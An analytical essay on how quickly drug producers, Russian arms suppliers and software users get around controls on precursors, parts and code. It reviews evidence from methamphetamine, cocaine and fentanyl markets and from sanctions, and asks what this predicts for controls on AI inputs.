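# How fast adversaries get around controls on precursors, parts and software, and what that predicts for AI

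## What component controls are and how their lifetime is measured

A component control is a legal or technical restriction on an input to a product rather than on the product itself. For example, a component control on methamphetamine limits who may buy the ephedrine used to make it. Governments have put such controls on chemicals, electronic parts, machine tools and software, and more recently on the chips that run artificial intelligence. The people these controls target usually find a way around them. How soon they do, and how much of the lost supply comes back, varies widely, and the common ways of measuring this produce different results.

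Inputs attract regulators because they are easier to see than the finished product. A methamphetamine laboratory hides. The firms that sell ephedrine, which also goes into cold tablets, trade in the open. The US Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1989 worked on those firms: it obliged importers, manufacturers and distributors to keep records, report questionable dealings and give 15 days' notice of large imports or exports, and it let officials suspend shipments. Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, a review of twelve studies of such rules, sees their appeal in the fact that they work through paperwork and need no prisons. The expected effect runs through price. Producers lose an ingredient, output drops, the price rises and users buy less. (Chemists keep the word "precursor" for ingredients that end up in the drug molecule and call the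 rest "essential chemicals"; the laws cover both, and "precursor" commonly serves for both.)

Controls on parts work the same way. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a coalition led by the EU, the US, the UK and Japan restricted 50 types of goods that Russian weapons factories need, from bearings to machine tools. Integrated circuits are at the top of this Common High Priority (CHP) list because precision-guided weapons depend on them, Russia does not make them, and few manufacturers in the world do (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*).

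The clearest software example is encryption code, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can open them. Programmers usually get it from a library, a collection of routines that they build into their own programs, so restricting the library also restricts every program that would contain it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) recounts how the US government put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed the source code of one algorithm on a T-shirt. Court rulings and executive decisions later undid the restrictions.

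A chokepoint is an input that a product needs and that few suppliers can provide. Enriched uranium is the classic example and the integrated circuit comes close, but code short enough to fit on a T-shirt clearly doesn't qualify.

Controls also differ in how they describe their targets. An item list names single things. The CHP list is one, and the European Commission recently added nine drug precursors to another, as the professional society ISSUP reported in *EU controls nine drug precursors following first EUDA assessments*. A customs officer can apply a list by reading a label, but a chemist can avoid it by changing the molecule. A class definition covers everything that shares some feature. The 1989 US rules left out mixtures containing acetic anhydride, a chemical used to make heroin, so in 2005 the government regulated every mixture with more than 20% of it. An end-use control depends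 on who will use the item and for what. From July 2003 Canada required unlicensed dealers who bought ephedrine above a set quantity to declare what it was for. How well this works depends on how willing somebody is to check the declarations. Laws often combine these types, and most set a quantity below which nobody has to report anything.

### Four routes around a control

Giommoni lists what a drug producer can do when a chemical disappears from the market: leave the business, change the recipe, or get the same chemical by smuggling or theft. If we include parts and software, an adversary has four ways to keep operating.

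- **Redesigning the product** so that it falls outside the rule. In drug production this has created designer precursors, chemicals made to replace a controlled one while staying off the list. EUDA's *Drug supply, production and precursors* (2026), from the EU's drugs agency, describes producers as switching continually to uncontrolled chemicals.
- **Buying through others.** China now accounts for about three quarters of reported CHP exports to Russia. For two types of microchip Hong Kong took over the volumes that coalition countries used to ship, and Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that many of the chips are still coalition-made.
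- **Making the part oneself.** Dutch authorities dismantled 27 laboratories in 2024 that were producing BMK, a controlled precursor of amphetamine.
- **Copying.** This works only for information goods, things such as a file or a method that people can duplicate at almost no cost without the original holder losing anything.

Copying differs from the other three routes because it only has to succeed once. Someone who gets one file out has, for practical purposes, an unlimited supply, while a smuggler has to get each new crate through. Adversaries may also respond by displacement, moving the blocked activity to another place, method, supplier or target. Displacement often accompanies these four routes and complicates measurement.

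### Workaround time, recovery time and residual cost

People who say that a control "lasted six months" may mean any of three things. Workaround time runs from the start of the control to the first documented successful evasion. Recovery time runs until supply, price or use is back near its old level. Residual cost is whatever remains after adversaries have adapted: a higher price, a worse product, a smaller volume. Recovery time also depends on which series one watches. After the shutdown of a methamphetamine chemical supplier in 1995, the price rise lasted four months, while purity and hospital admissions needed about 18, according to the review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*

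A hypothetical example shows how widely the measures can differ. Buyers use 100 units of a part each month until a control cuts supply to zero. At the end of month 1, someone gets the first shipment through. Supply then rises steadily, reaching 50 units a month by month 6 and 100 by month 11. The price settles permanently at 30% above its old level.

The total supply denied is the area between the old level and the actual level over time. If S₀ is the old monthly supply and S(t) the supply at time t, the amount denied up to time T is

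D(T) = ∫₀ᵀ [S₀ − S(t)] dt.

Since supply moves in straight lines here, the average shortfall in each stretch times its length is enough:

| Months since the control | Supply (units a month) | Average shortfall | Units denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 to 6 | rises from 0 to 50 | 75 | 375 |
| 6 to 11 | rises from 50 to 100 | 25 | 125 |
| Total | | | 600 |

The control denied six months' worth of supply. Its workaround time was one month, and five sixths of the denial came after the first evasion. A newspaper could accurately report the smuggled shipment in month 1, but it would be wrong to call the shipment proof that the control had failed.

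If buyers pay the 30% premium and keep buying the same quantity, the denied supply stays at 600 units, but they have less to spend on other things for as long as the premium lasts. If they instead cut purchases by half a percent for every percent increase in price, supply levels off at 85 units a month halfway through month 10, and the market stays 15 units short every month after that. Over five years the denied supply comes to about 1,350 units, more than half of it lost after supply levels off, so a modest lasting price increase can eventually deny more supply than the larger shortage at the start.

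Using the old level as S₀ is right only if demand would otherwise have stayed the same. Russia's total CHP imports have been down by more than half in value for an extended period, but the war raised its need for these goods over the same years, so a comparison with the pre-war level understates the controls' effect.

### How researchers estimate the effect

Researchers can't observe the same market both with and without a control, so they have to estimate what would have happened without it. For drug controls, they mostly use interrupted time series, as did 24 of the 26 studies in the review by Giommoni and colleagues. They collect regular data, such as monthly figures for purity or hospital admissions, fit a model to the trend, seasonal swings and month-to-month persistence, and test whether the level shifts at the date of the control.

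The weakness is that the estimate also captures the effects of anything else that happened around that date. Giommoni and colleagues rated this risk as high in seven of the 26. One example is a December 2006 US rule on sodium permanganate, a chemical used in cocaine processing. Cocaine became scarcer in the United States from 2007, and James Cunningham's research team credited the rule. But in July 2006 Colombia had appointed a new defence minister, who moved the anti-drug effort away from spraying coca fields and towards laboratories and shipments. Cocaine seizures rose by 60% between 2006 and 2009. Giommoni also questions the timing, because cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian field to an American street, which makes an immediate effect on retail purity hard to explain.

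A measured recovery time is also unreliable if its start date is wrong. Cunningham's team dated Mexico's restrictions to November 2005 in two papers and to January 2005 in a third. In January, Mexico had only decided to tighten its rules, but that date coincides with a turn in the data. Giommoni found no evidence of manipulation. When a government issues several rules in quick succession, as Canada did with three between January 2003 and January 2004, their separate effects are nearly impossible to distinguish.

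Comparison groups help separate the effect of a control from other causes. If methamphetamine admissions fall after a control and heroin admissions do not, a general change in policing or hospital practice is a less likely cause. In trade research, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov compared sanctioned goods with other goods and found that EU exports to Russia fell around 80% more steeply for the sanctioned ones. Korhonen and Simola compared 26 sanctioning exporters with 14 non-sanctioning ones and concluded that Russia had replaced some, but not all, of the lost goods.

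The comparison fails when controls also affect the comparison group. Idaho introduced its own precursor rule at the same time as Oregon, so it can't serve as a benchmark for Oregon. Displacement is a worse problem, because if production moves next door, the neighbour's figures rise and the gap between the two overstates what the control achieved. Percentages can also exaggerate rerouting when the base is small. Chupilkin and colleagues found that EU exports of sanctioned goods to three countries in the Caucasus and Central Asia rose by an extra 30%, but this increase equalled only a small fraction of the direct trade that had disappeared.

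Trade records are missing or incomplete for some of the places where evasion is suspected. Russia stopped publishing product-level figures in 2022, so Risinger and Hilgenstock add up what its trading partners report selling to it. They estimate that this covers 97–98% of imports, but the data omit the United Arab Emirates and are incomplete for Hong Kong and Kazakhstan, all suspected transit points. Partners who fear sanctions also have a reason to hide sales. Even accurate records can mislead if they measure value rather than quantity. The Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform, in *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, reported that Russia's imports of Chinese ball bearings rose by 76% in dollars between 2021 and 2024 while the volume fell by 13%. The price per unit had doubled, so the dollar figures alone would wrongly suggest that supply had fully recovered.

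Measuring residual cost by prices requires a benchmark, and the choice of benchmark changes the result. Risinger and Hilgenstock put Russia's premium on Chinese CHP goods at around 300% in 2025, four times what China's other customers pay. When they compare what Russia pays all its suppliers with the world price, the premium is below 50% for most of the war. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and neither is purely the effect of the controls, since Russia already paid China a premium in 2021. Drug prices are hard to interpret for a different reason. Short-term changes in a drug market appear first in purity, while prices hold fairly steady, according to UNODC's *Drug Trafficking and Cultivation* (2026), the notes to the UN drug office's statistics. If a dealer halves the purity and keeps the price, buyers pay twice as much for the same amount of the drug, but the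 street price recorded in a table stays the same.

Seizures are the most quoted of these measures and probably the worst. They depend both on how much is being moved and on how hard the police are looking. Researchers tend to read a fall in seizures after a control as a sign of smaller supply, but in Colombia after 2006 a rise in seizures reflected a tougher campaign. A few big cases can also swing the total, as the EU's drugs agency, then called the EMCDDA, warned in its *Statistical Bulletin 2021* (2021). In 2024 EU countries reported three seizures of acetic anhydride, a heroin precursor, totalling 15,038 litres. That was about twenty times the 740 litres seized the year before, but we can infer very little about heroin from the rise.

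The same difficulty applies to the more encouraging fall in EU seizures of chemicals for synthetic drugs, from 178 tonnes in 2023 to 64 tonnes in 2024. EUDA attributes the drop to new international listings and may well be right, but seizures of known chemicals fall both when producers give up and when they switch to chemicals that customs officers are not yet looking for. Preliminary figures for 2025 already include two tonnes of new, unlisted alternatives from Spain.

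### The argument about AI

Many people who write about AI policy expect component controls to do badly there. Their reasoning, put as a chain, goes like this:

1. Adversaries evade component controls.
2. They evade them faster where substitutes are cheap.
3. Information is the cheapest thing to substitute, since a copy costs almost nothing.
4. The components of AI are mostly information: code, data, published methods and model weights, the trained numbers that make up a finished model.
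5. So controls on AI components will be short-lived.

An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025), says that export controls cannot keep up with a technology that is "cheap to copy, easy to repurpose, and spreading at internet speed". Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nuclear non-proliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They say that AI has no such physical bottleneck, that its core techniques are well known, and that the best models are at most a few months ahead of the publicly available ones.

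The AI policy researcher Helen Toner reaches a similar conclusion with an argument that doesn't depend on copying. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she points out that once a model has reached some level of performance, the cost of reaching that level again drops steeply, so an adversary can build an equivalent a couple of years later on much cheaper hardware without stealing anything. If she is right, the conclusion could hold even if a developer keeps its files perfectly secure.

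Chips are the obvious exception to the fourth step, and whether the other steps hold has to be settled by evidence. The argument also depends on what "short-lived" means. A short workaround time is easy to predict, but the invented market had one and still lost most of the denied supply afterward. Showing that AI controls are hardly worth having also requires a short recovery time and a small residual cost.

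## How long drug precursor controls disrupted supply

Governments have restricted the ingredients of illegal drugs since the late 1980s. Giommoni and colleagues reviewed research on these controls and found 26 usable studies, covering 37 interventions. Most of the interventions were new rules, and two were police closures of companies that diverted chemicals to drug makers. The reviewers judged 14 interventions effective and 23 ineffective.

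Whether a control worked depended largely on where in the trade it applied. Both closures worked, as did five of the ten rules on wholesale trade, but only seven of the 25 rules on retail sales did, most of which limit how much cold medicine a customer can buy. The retail count is generous because it includes four American state measures after which police found fewer methamphetamine laboratories, but researchers found no change in the drug's price where they checked it.

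### Recovery times by drug

In the best cases drug prices doubled, hospital admissions halved and reported use fell by a third, with no evidence that users moved to other drugs. According to Giommoni and colleagues, these effects lasted four months to about two years for methamphetamine and two to five years for heroin. For cocaine, they report effects lasting one to two years after the US Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1989, and at least seven years after a 2006 rule on sodium permanganate. The table shows the main successes in their review.

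| Control | Drug | Reported effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 US Act | Heroin | Price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2 to 5 years |
| 1989 US Act | Cocaine | Price up 36%, seizures down 28% | 1 to 2 years |
| 1989 US Act | Methamphetamine | Hospital admissions in California down 35% | Up to 3 years |
| 1995 closure of a US supplier | Methamphetamine | Hospital admissions in California down 50% | Price 4 months, admissions about 18 |
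| 1997 US rule | Methamphetamine | Treatment admissions in California down 31% | 4 years |
| 2006 US sodium permanganate rule | Cocaine | Price up 100%, past-year use down 32% | Little or no recovery after 5 to 8 years |
| 2007 closure of a Mexican company | Methamphetamine | US past-year use down 35% | Still lower when the data ended in 2014 |

For methamphetamine, most of the shock is typically gone within two years, but two years is too low a ceiling. In several rows, some indicators stayed below their old level for much longer, although many other things could have kept them down in that time.

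Giommoni and colleagues attribute the differences between drugs to how easily producers can adapt. Methamphetamine makers can change the recipe, switch precursors or move the laboratory. Heroin and cocaine producers can't relocate as easily and have fewer chemicals to choose from.

The history of the permanganates partly fits this pattern. The 1989 Act restricted potassium permanganate, which cocaine producers use in processing, and the cocaine market recovered within two years. In the early 2000s American production and exports of sodium permanganate, a direct substitute, surged. The 2006 rule restricted that too, and the researchers saw almost no recovery. Losing this substitute may not explain why the second rule's effect lasted, because the market had recovered from the first rule about a decade before the surge. Producers must have found some other way around the first rule, and nobody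 has shown why the 2006 rule would have closed it off.

The ranking of the drugs also rests on few studies, one for heroin and three for cocaine. Cunningham's team wrote the heroin study and two of the cocaine studies.

The review gives three main reasons for the failures. Some rules restricted chemicals that drug makers weren't using. Heroin producers relied on pure acetic anhydride, which the 1989 Act already covered, so when the US government added mixtures in 2005, heroin's price, purity and seizures did not change. The rule may still have removed a later fallback, which market data can't show. Other rules affected only small producers, because large laboratories don't buy their ingredients at pharmacies. In other cases, suppliers found another source. After the Czech Republic tightened retail sales in 2009, organised groups took over the trade and brought in precursors from neighbouring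 countries with looser rules. Canada's rules of 2003 and 2004 seem to have backfired. Mexican producers filled the gap, and the purity of American methamphetamine rose by about 15 percentage points after each of the first two rules.

None of the studies examines enforcement closely, so it is unclear whether the durable controls were better designed or whether officials enforced them more strictly.

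### The methamphetamine shock of 1995

The best-documented disruption began in mid-1995, when US authorities closed a supplier that was diverting precursors to methamphetamine makers. Use of the drug had been rising until then, and the loss of supply was abrupt. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) tracked the drug's price and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, arrests, and drug tests on people under arrest throughout the disruption.

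The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity dropped from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions for the drug fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, felony methamphetamine arrests by 50% and positive tests among arrestees by 55%. Hospital admissions for the comparison drugs, marijuana, heroin and cocaine, didn't change. Property and violent crime, which are among the problems people most often blame on methamphetamine, did not fall substantially.

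The price was back at its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to theirs within 18.

Dobkin and Nicosia later wrote with Matthew Weinberg, in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2013), that this disruption and a heroin shortage in Australia were probably the largest and most abrupt drops in drug availability in any developed country in 40 years. They warned against using such events to predict the effects of an ordinary control. If modest shortages mainly affect casual users, the effects of a large shortage can't simply be scaled down to estimate those of a small one.

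### Retail limits and imports from Mexico

The ordinary control they studied was the retail limit on cold medicine. Its origin shows how workarounds cut short the effects of earlier controls. The 1989 Act covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk powder but not in tablets. The next federal rule added ephedrine tablets. Two later rules restricted larger sales of medicines containing the precursors but exempted blister packs. Each time, producers moved to whatever source was still uncontrolled, until many American laboratories were using ordinary cold medicine.

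Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much pseudoephedrine a customer could buy and made shops keep it behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most also required identification. Because the states acted on different dates, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that already had a law with states that didn't yet, month by month, which removes the effect of anything that changed nationwide at the same time. They estimate that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. Most of the laboratories eliminated were small, so domestic production fell by less, about 25%.

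Methamphetamine consumption did not fall. Dobkin and colleagues found no rise in the drug's price after adjusting for quality, and no significant change in drug arrests or in positive drug tests at work and in hospitals. People were apparently getting methamphetamine from outside their state.

Freylejer and Orr (2023) quantified this, also using the differences in timing between states. According to Giommoni and colleagues' account of the study, the controls raised the cost of producing methamphetamine in the United States by 114–190%, and dealers turned to imports from Mexico. Imports rose from around 60% of the market to 75–85% near the south-western border, and from 40% to 60–75% in the places farthest from it. This substitution cancelled 62–83% of the price increase that the controls would otherwise have caused.

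If buyers would have paid twice as much without the extra imports, they paid only 17–38% more with them. An increase that small is easy to miss in noisy street prices, which may be why Dobkin and colleagues found none.

The laws had a real benefit because they reduced domestic production, and methamphetamine laboratories are hazardous and leave toxic waste. But the supply of the drug returned even though domestic production did not, so counting only American laboratories would wrongly suggest that the laws had a lasting effect on supply.

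### Doubts about the largest effects

Many of the large estimates for methamphetamine come from Cunningham's team. Cunningham and Liu (2003) reported that hospital admissions fell by 35% in California after the 1989 Act, and by more in three western states after the rules of 1995 and 1997. Reuter and Caulkins (2003) checked these results against other indicators in an accompanying editorial, *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, and found mixed support.

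Their most serious doubt concerned 1989, when emergency-room visits involving methamphetamine fell, but those involving heroin and marijuana also fell by about a third. That August, a drug syndicate assassinated the leading candidate for the Colombian presidency. The Colombian and US governments responded by attacking the cocaine trade, and American drug arrests and seizures rose to record levels. Whatever reduced the heroin and marijuana visits may have reduced the methamphetamine visits too.

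One study found that after the 1997 rule, positive tests among arrestees fell in only one of five western cities, and national treatment admissions didn't fall. Results were better for the 1995 rule. In San Diego, the share of male arrestees testing positive fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. But a shortage should raise prices, and the study's price data showed no increase in 1995.

Later research answered part of this. Dobkin and Nicosia, working independently of Cunningham, found that the price did rise steeply in 1995. A four-month spike can easily disappear in a national series with one figure per quarter. Heroin and cocaine are poor comparison drugs for 1989 because the Act restricted their ingredients too. Cunningham's team later found that heroin and cocaine prices rose after the Act while the price of marijuana, which needs no precursor, did not, as one would expect if the Act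 was responsible. But this doesn't explain the fall in marijuana-related emergency visits, so the 1989 estimates are still less secure than those for 1995.

Reuter and Caulkins also criticized Cunningham and Liu for measuring the size of the initial drop rather than the total shortfall over time, a criticism that applies to most of this literature. If hospital admissions fell by 50% after the 1995 closure and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the average shortfall was 25%, and the closure prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. This benefit is substantial, but much smaller than "admissions halved" suggests. The rule also burdens pharmacies and patients for as long as it is in force, so if producers adapt quickly, a control that was worth having in its first year may not be worth having over ten years.

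The 2006 permanganate rule has attracted the most scepticism. In a 2015 commentary, Caulkins called its reported effects "unprecedented and wholly unanticipated". Colombia's 2006 campaign and the long time cocaine takes to reach American streets both count against them. Giommoni and colleagues defend the general finding that controls can work, since it holds across periods, drugs and authors, but they agree that the permanganate result needs more evidence. They propose looking at other countries, which also import cocaine from South America and so should have had shortages too. Finding no shortages would weaken the claim, but a shortage in Europe wouldn't prove it, because the Colombian campaign would have had the same effect.

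### The fentanyl shortage

None of the 26 studies covers fentanyl, the synthetic opioid that now causes most American overdose deaths. The largest claim for precursor controls is about fentanyl, and Reuter and Caulkins are among those making it.

US deaths from synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold in 15 years, to a peak of 76,000 in 2023. They began to drop in the middle of that year, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate of fentanyl deaths had fallen by over a third. To explain the drop, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues suggest in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (*Science*, January 2026) that the fentanyl trade suffered a major disruption, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions".

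*Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026) describes in detail the researchers' evidence, which comes from several unrelated sources. A shortage would show first in the drug's purity, and the average purity of fentanyl powder seized in the United States fell from about 25% in 2023 to 11% at the end of 2024. The number of police seizures also fell by 37% between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. The researchers think it unlikely that police had lost interest in such a prominent drug.

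Users also noticed the disruption. Vangelov and Reuter, in *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, counted the threads that mentioned "drought" in a fentanyl forum on Reddit. Between January 2020 and June 2023, the word appeared in 18 of 13,682 threads, or about one in 760. From July 2023 to October 2024, it appeared in 143 of 3,993, or about one in 28. Terms for higher prices and lower quality also became more common, which makes it less likely that "drought" had simply caught on as a word.

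The main reason to suspect that the supply disruption began in China is that opioid deaths and hospital admissions also started to decline in Canada, in the third quarter of 2023. Mexican cartels make most of the fentanyl that Americans use, whereas Canadian traffickers largely make their own, so a crackdown at the Mexican border or a war between cartels should not have affected Canada. Both industries use Chinese precursors. Caulkins told the Washington Examiner, in *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*, that something happened in China, "whether it was official action or otherwise".

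### Rival explanations

Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, repeated the purity analysis region by region. While purity doubled, from 12.8% in July 2022 to 25.8% in September 2023, the monthly rate of fentanyl deaths fell by 45% in the Midwest, 20% in the Northeast and 15% in the South. It rose only in the West, by 9%. If purity determines deaths, deaths should have risen over those months. In the following year purity and deaths fell together in all four regions.

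But many other things were falling at that time. Vangelov and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths. Dasgupta's team found that deaths correlated more strongly with inflation (0.63) and consumer sentiment (−0.73), neither of which can directly cause overdoses. Once they removed the trend and month-to-month momentum from the data, both of these correlations changed sign. The match between purity and deaths could therefore be a coincidence of post-pandemic trends.

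A change in sampling may account for some of the peak in purity, and so for some of the fall after it. In 2023 and 2024 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) directed its laboratories towards seizures of more than 800 grams, which tend to be purer than what dealers sell on the street.

These are good reasons to distrust the purity series, but they are weaker evidence against the shortage itself. The regional models had only 12 to 15 monthly observations each, and they tested whether unexpected monthly changes in purity were followed by matching changes in deaths. A slow nationwide decline would be hard to detect that way. Even so, the estimates for the year of falling purity, multiplied by the 13.5-point fall, would account for about 19% of the drop in deaths in the South and 36–38% in the other three regions. This calculation is very rough, since only the estimates for the Northeast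 and Midwest were statistically significant.

A different measure gives a lower estimate of the shortage's effect. *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality* (Dahlen, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used fentanyl's share of all drug seizures, which fell from 28.8% to 23.2% while opioid deaths halved. It found that this decline was associated with about 340 fewer deaths a month, or 9.2% of the total fall. That estimate is probably too low. The measure misses dilution because it counts seizures of weak and strong fentanyl the same. The model also includes a separate term for each month, which absorbs anything that affects every state at once, as a national shortage would.

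The timing across states is harder to reconcile with a single shock. According to a Johns Hopkins University white paper published in October and summarised in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026), overdose death rates peaked in eight states in 2020, in 17 more in 2021 and in another 20 before mid-2023. So something had reversed the trend in 45 states before the supposed shock. A shortage could still have sped up the decline, and the steepest falls in all four regions came in 2024.

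Brown University's *Fewer overdoses, not increased naloxone use, may help explain decline* (2026) reports that overdoses became less frequent and that people did not use naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, in a growing share of them. That share should have grown if naloxone, the most popular alternative explanation, had caused the decline in deaths.

A shrinking number of users would explain that. Doctors have prescribed far fewer opioids since 2011, so fewer people become addicted. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* mentions a model, published in 2022 before anyone had heard of a fentanyl drought, that predicted opioid deaths would peak in 2023. The epidemic may also have killed so many of the people most at risk that fewer remained to die. The Cato Institute's *The Overdose Decline and the Limits of Single-Cause Explanations* quotes Donald Burke, who studies the long-run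 trend in overdoses, as suggesting that deaths during the pandemic had used up some of the "fuel for the fire".

In August, Midgette and Reuter (2026) compared five possible causes in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*. They concluded that neither of the two policies they examined for reducing demand or the risk of death was likely to have had a substantial effect. Two changes in the drug supply "may have played a role", and they couldn't assess the fifth cause, an epidemiological explanation. Their verdict is noticeably cautious given that Reuter also co-wrote the *Science* paper and has a stake in its stronger conclusion.

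### How much of it was China's doing

The argument that precursor controls reduced deaths depends on three separate claims: that fentanyl became scarcer or weaker, that Chinese controls caused this change, and that the change reduced deaths.

There is good evidence that fentanyl became weaker, and not all of it depends on powder seizures. According to Kiowa County Press' *Drop in opioid overdose deaths nears 50 percent since 2023*, the DEA found a potentially lethal dose in 29% of the pills it seized in fiscal 2025, down from 76% in fiscal 2023. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026), a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) study dated 3 December, used urine tests from patients in addiction treatment, which do not depend on police sampling. Fentanyl concentrations in these tests fell by 38% in the Northeast,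 34% in the Midwest and 65% in the South between the first quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2026.

Weaker fentanyl very likely prevented some deaths, because the risk of a fatal overdose rises with the dose. In British Columbia, where drug-checking services test the drugs people buy, each additional percentage point of fentanyl was associated with 0.072 more deaths a month per 100,000 people, though the relationship varied widely between districts. In Toronto, deaths peaked around the turn of 2021, but purity stayed high until early 2024. The shortage could explain anywhere from a tenth to well over a third of the decline in deaths, and no current estimate is reliable enough to narrow that range.

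The link to Chinese controls is the weakest of the three because the dates do not fit. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023, Chinese authorities removed online advertisements for precursors, shut down several marketplaces and warned chemical companies. The DEA later described Chinese suppliers as "wary" of foreign buyers, which is consistent with the controls working. But the fact-checking site PolitiFact reported that official Chinese statements place the start of the action in late 2023. By then, deaths had been falling for months and Reddit users had been complaining of a drought since July.

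Chinese officials may have put pressure on sellers before they announced anything, but nobody outside China seems to know. Fortune's *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years* (2026) called the paper "a bit speculative" and noted how little information there is about what China did. It quoted Reuter as saying of the paper that "we thought we could make a case". The shared decline in Canada and the United States makes a common upstream cause plausible, but it doesn't show that the cause was a regulation. A regulation that took effect in November can't have started a decline that began in the summer, though it could have deepened or prolonged it.

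### Why so long a shortage is unusual

If controls caused the fentanyl shortage, it has lasted longer than earlier cases would predict. Fentanyl is fully synthetic, like methamphetamine, and its makers can also switch chemicals, methods and locations. By Giommoni and colleagues' reasoning, supply should have recovered within two years. Driscoll (2026), in *Study*, an account from Vangelov and Reuter's university, observed in January 2026 that the decline had already lasted longer than experts expected, even though producers still had other chemicals and methods available. Deaths had begun to fall two and a half years earlier.

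Deaths have kept falling since. Dasgupta reports an estimated 66,937 deaths in the 12 months to April 2026, 40.5% below the peak of 112,418 in the year to August 2023. But the decline is slowing. In November the CDC estimated the latest annual fall at 12%, and Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, counted 430 counties where deaths had risen. Reuter and his colleagues suspect that producers in Mexico and Canada have found other suppliers.

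The American West may show what a recovery in supply looks like. Tanz and colleagues found that fentanyl concentrations in patients' urine there fell by 59% between the start of 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268% over the next two years. That left the concentration about 50% above its level at the start of 2023. The form of the drug also changed. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the share of western fentanyl deaths with signs of powder rose by 74%, and the share with signs of counterfeit pills, which are usually weaker, fell by 72%.

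By this measure, the West recovered within about three years at most, counting from the summer of 2023. Its recovery also makes a continuing precursor shortage a less likely explanation for the low concentrations elsewhere, because Mexican producers who could send strong powder to the West presumably had enough chemicals to make it. Something else may now be keeping concentrations low in the other regions, such as lower demand or a change in what dealers mix into the drug. Michigan Public (2026) reported in April that powerful sedatives were spreading through the supply, along with synthetic opioids often more potent than fentanyl. Where dealers replace fentanyl with these drugs, its concentration can stay low long after the supply of dangerous drugs has recovered.

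## Redesigning products to fall outside the rule

Any control has to define what it covers, so suppliers can look for a product that falls outside the definition but does almost the same job. The exemption for cold medicine in blister packs gave methamphetamine producers an easy way around the control, since only the packaging differed from the restricted product. Chemists and chip designers can change the product itself. The control's effect on their customers then depends on how long the redesign takes and how much worse the new product is.

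### Substitutes for BMK

European amphetamine laboratories used to make the drug from BMK, a fragrance ingredient that governments have controlled since the 1990s. EMCDDA's *Drug precursor developments in the European Union* (2019) credits the rules with stopping diversion from legal trade, and between 2006 and 2009 the supply of BMK was erratic. Suppliers responded with APAAN, an unlisted chemical that laboratories could turn into BMK.

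APAAN was an early designer precursor, and such chemicals now dominate the trade. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), authorities seized 28.9 tonnes of key precursors for amphetamine and methamphetamine in 2022, including 25.6 tonnes of designer precursors. The sequence below combines the Commission's record of listings with EMCDDA's detection dates. Some gaps are ranges because the records give only the year.

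| Substitute | First appearance in Europe | EU listing | Gap between the previous substitute's listing and this one's appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| APAAN | 2009–2011 | December 2013 | None (first in the series) |
| APAA | End of 2012 | 2020 | About 12 months before |
| MAPA | 2017 | 2020 | 25 to 47 months before |
| EAPA | By 2022 | 2022 | At most 35 months after |
| DEPAPD | By 2023 | 2023 | At most 23 months after |

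Each listing reduced seizures of the chemical it named. European seizures of APAAN fell from over 40 tonnes in 2013 to 11 tonnes in 2014, and seizures of APAA and MAPA declined after 2020. But in two cases, the replacement was on the market before the listing took effect.

A substitute chemical can appear years before it is used on a large scale. APAA turned up in 2012, but police did not find it in Dutch laboratories until 2016, and the Commission dates its emergence to 2018. Total seizures of designer precursors, including those for MDMA (ecstasy), show a similar delay. They fell from 53 tonnes in 2013 to 7 tonnes in 2015 and passed their old level only in 2018, when they reached 70 tonnes. After the 2020 listings they fell from 36 tonnes to 17, then rose to 41 tonnes in 2022 and 131 in 2023. So the trade took about five years to recover from the first listing and two from the later ones,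 although it did not pass the 2018 peak until 2023. These recovery times are rough because they are based on seizures.

The Commission says that listing a chemical can easily take a year. It has to publish the draft for comment, notify trading partners and give the Council and the European Parliament two months to object. It also says that criminals can design a replacement faster than that, but gives no figure. Judging by the table, design time hardly matters once suppliers keep a replacement in reserve. They then need only enough time to fill a new order, and they learn from the public consultation when to start.

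Switching to APAAN also cost little. In 2017 a litre of good BMK cost more than €1,000 on the Dutch black market. The EMCDDA calculates that the raw material for making a litre from APAAN cost about a tenth as much. This comparison leaves out an extra processing stage, which needs more chemicals and produces acidic waste. Producers dump much of this waste, so landowners and local authorities pay part of the extra cost.

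There is little evidence that the listings made the drugs scarce. EUDA reports that between 2014 and 2024, the quantity seized in the EU rose by 150% for amphetamine and more than elevenfold for methamphetamine. Harder searching by police may have contributed to the rise, but the agency also judges that availability remains high.

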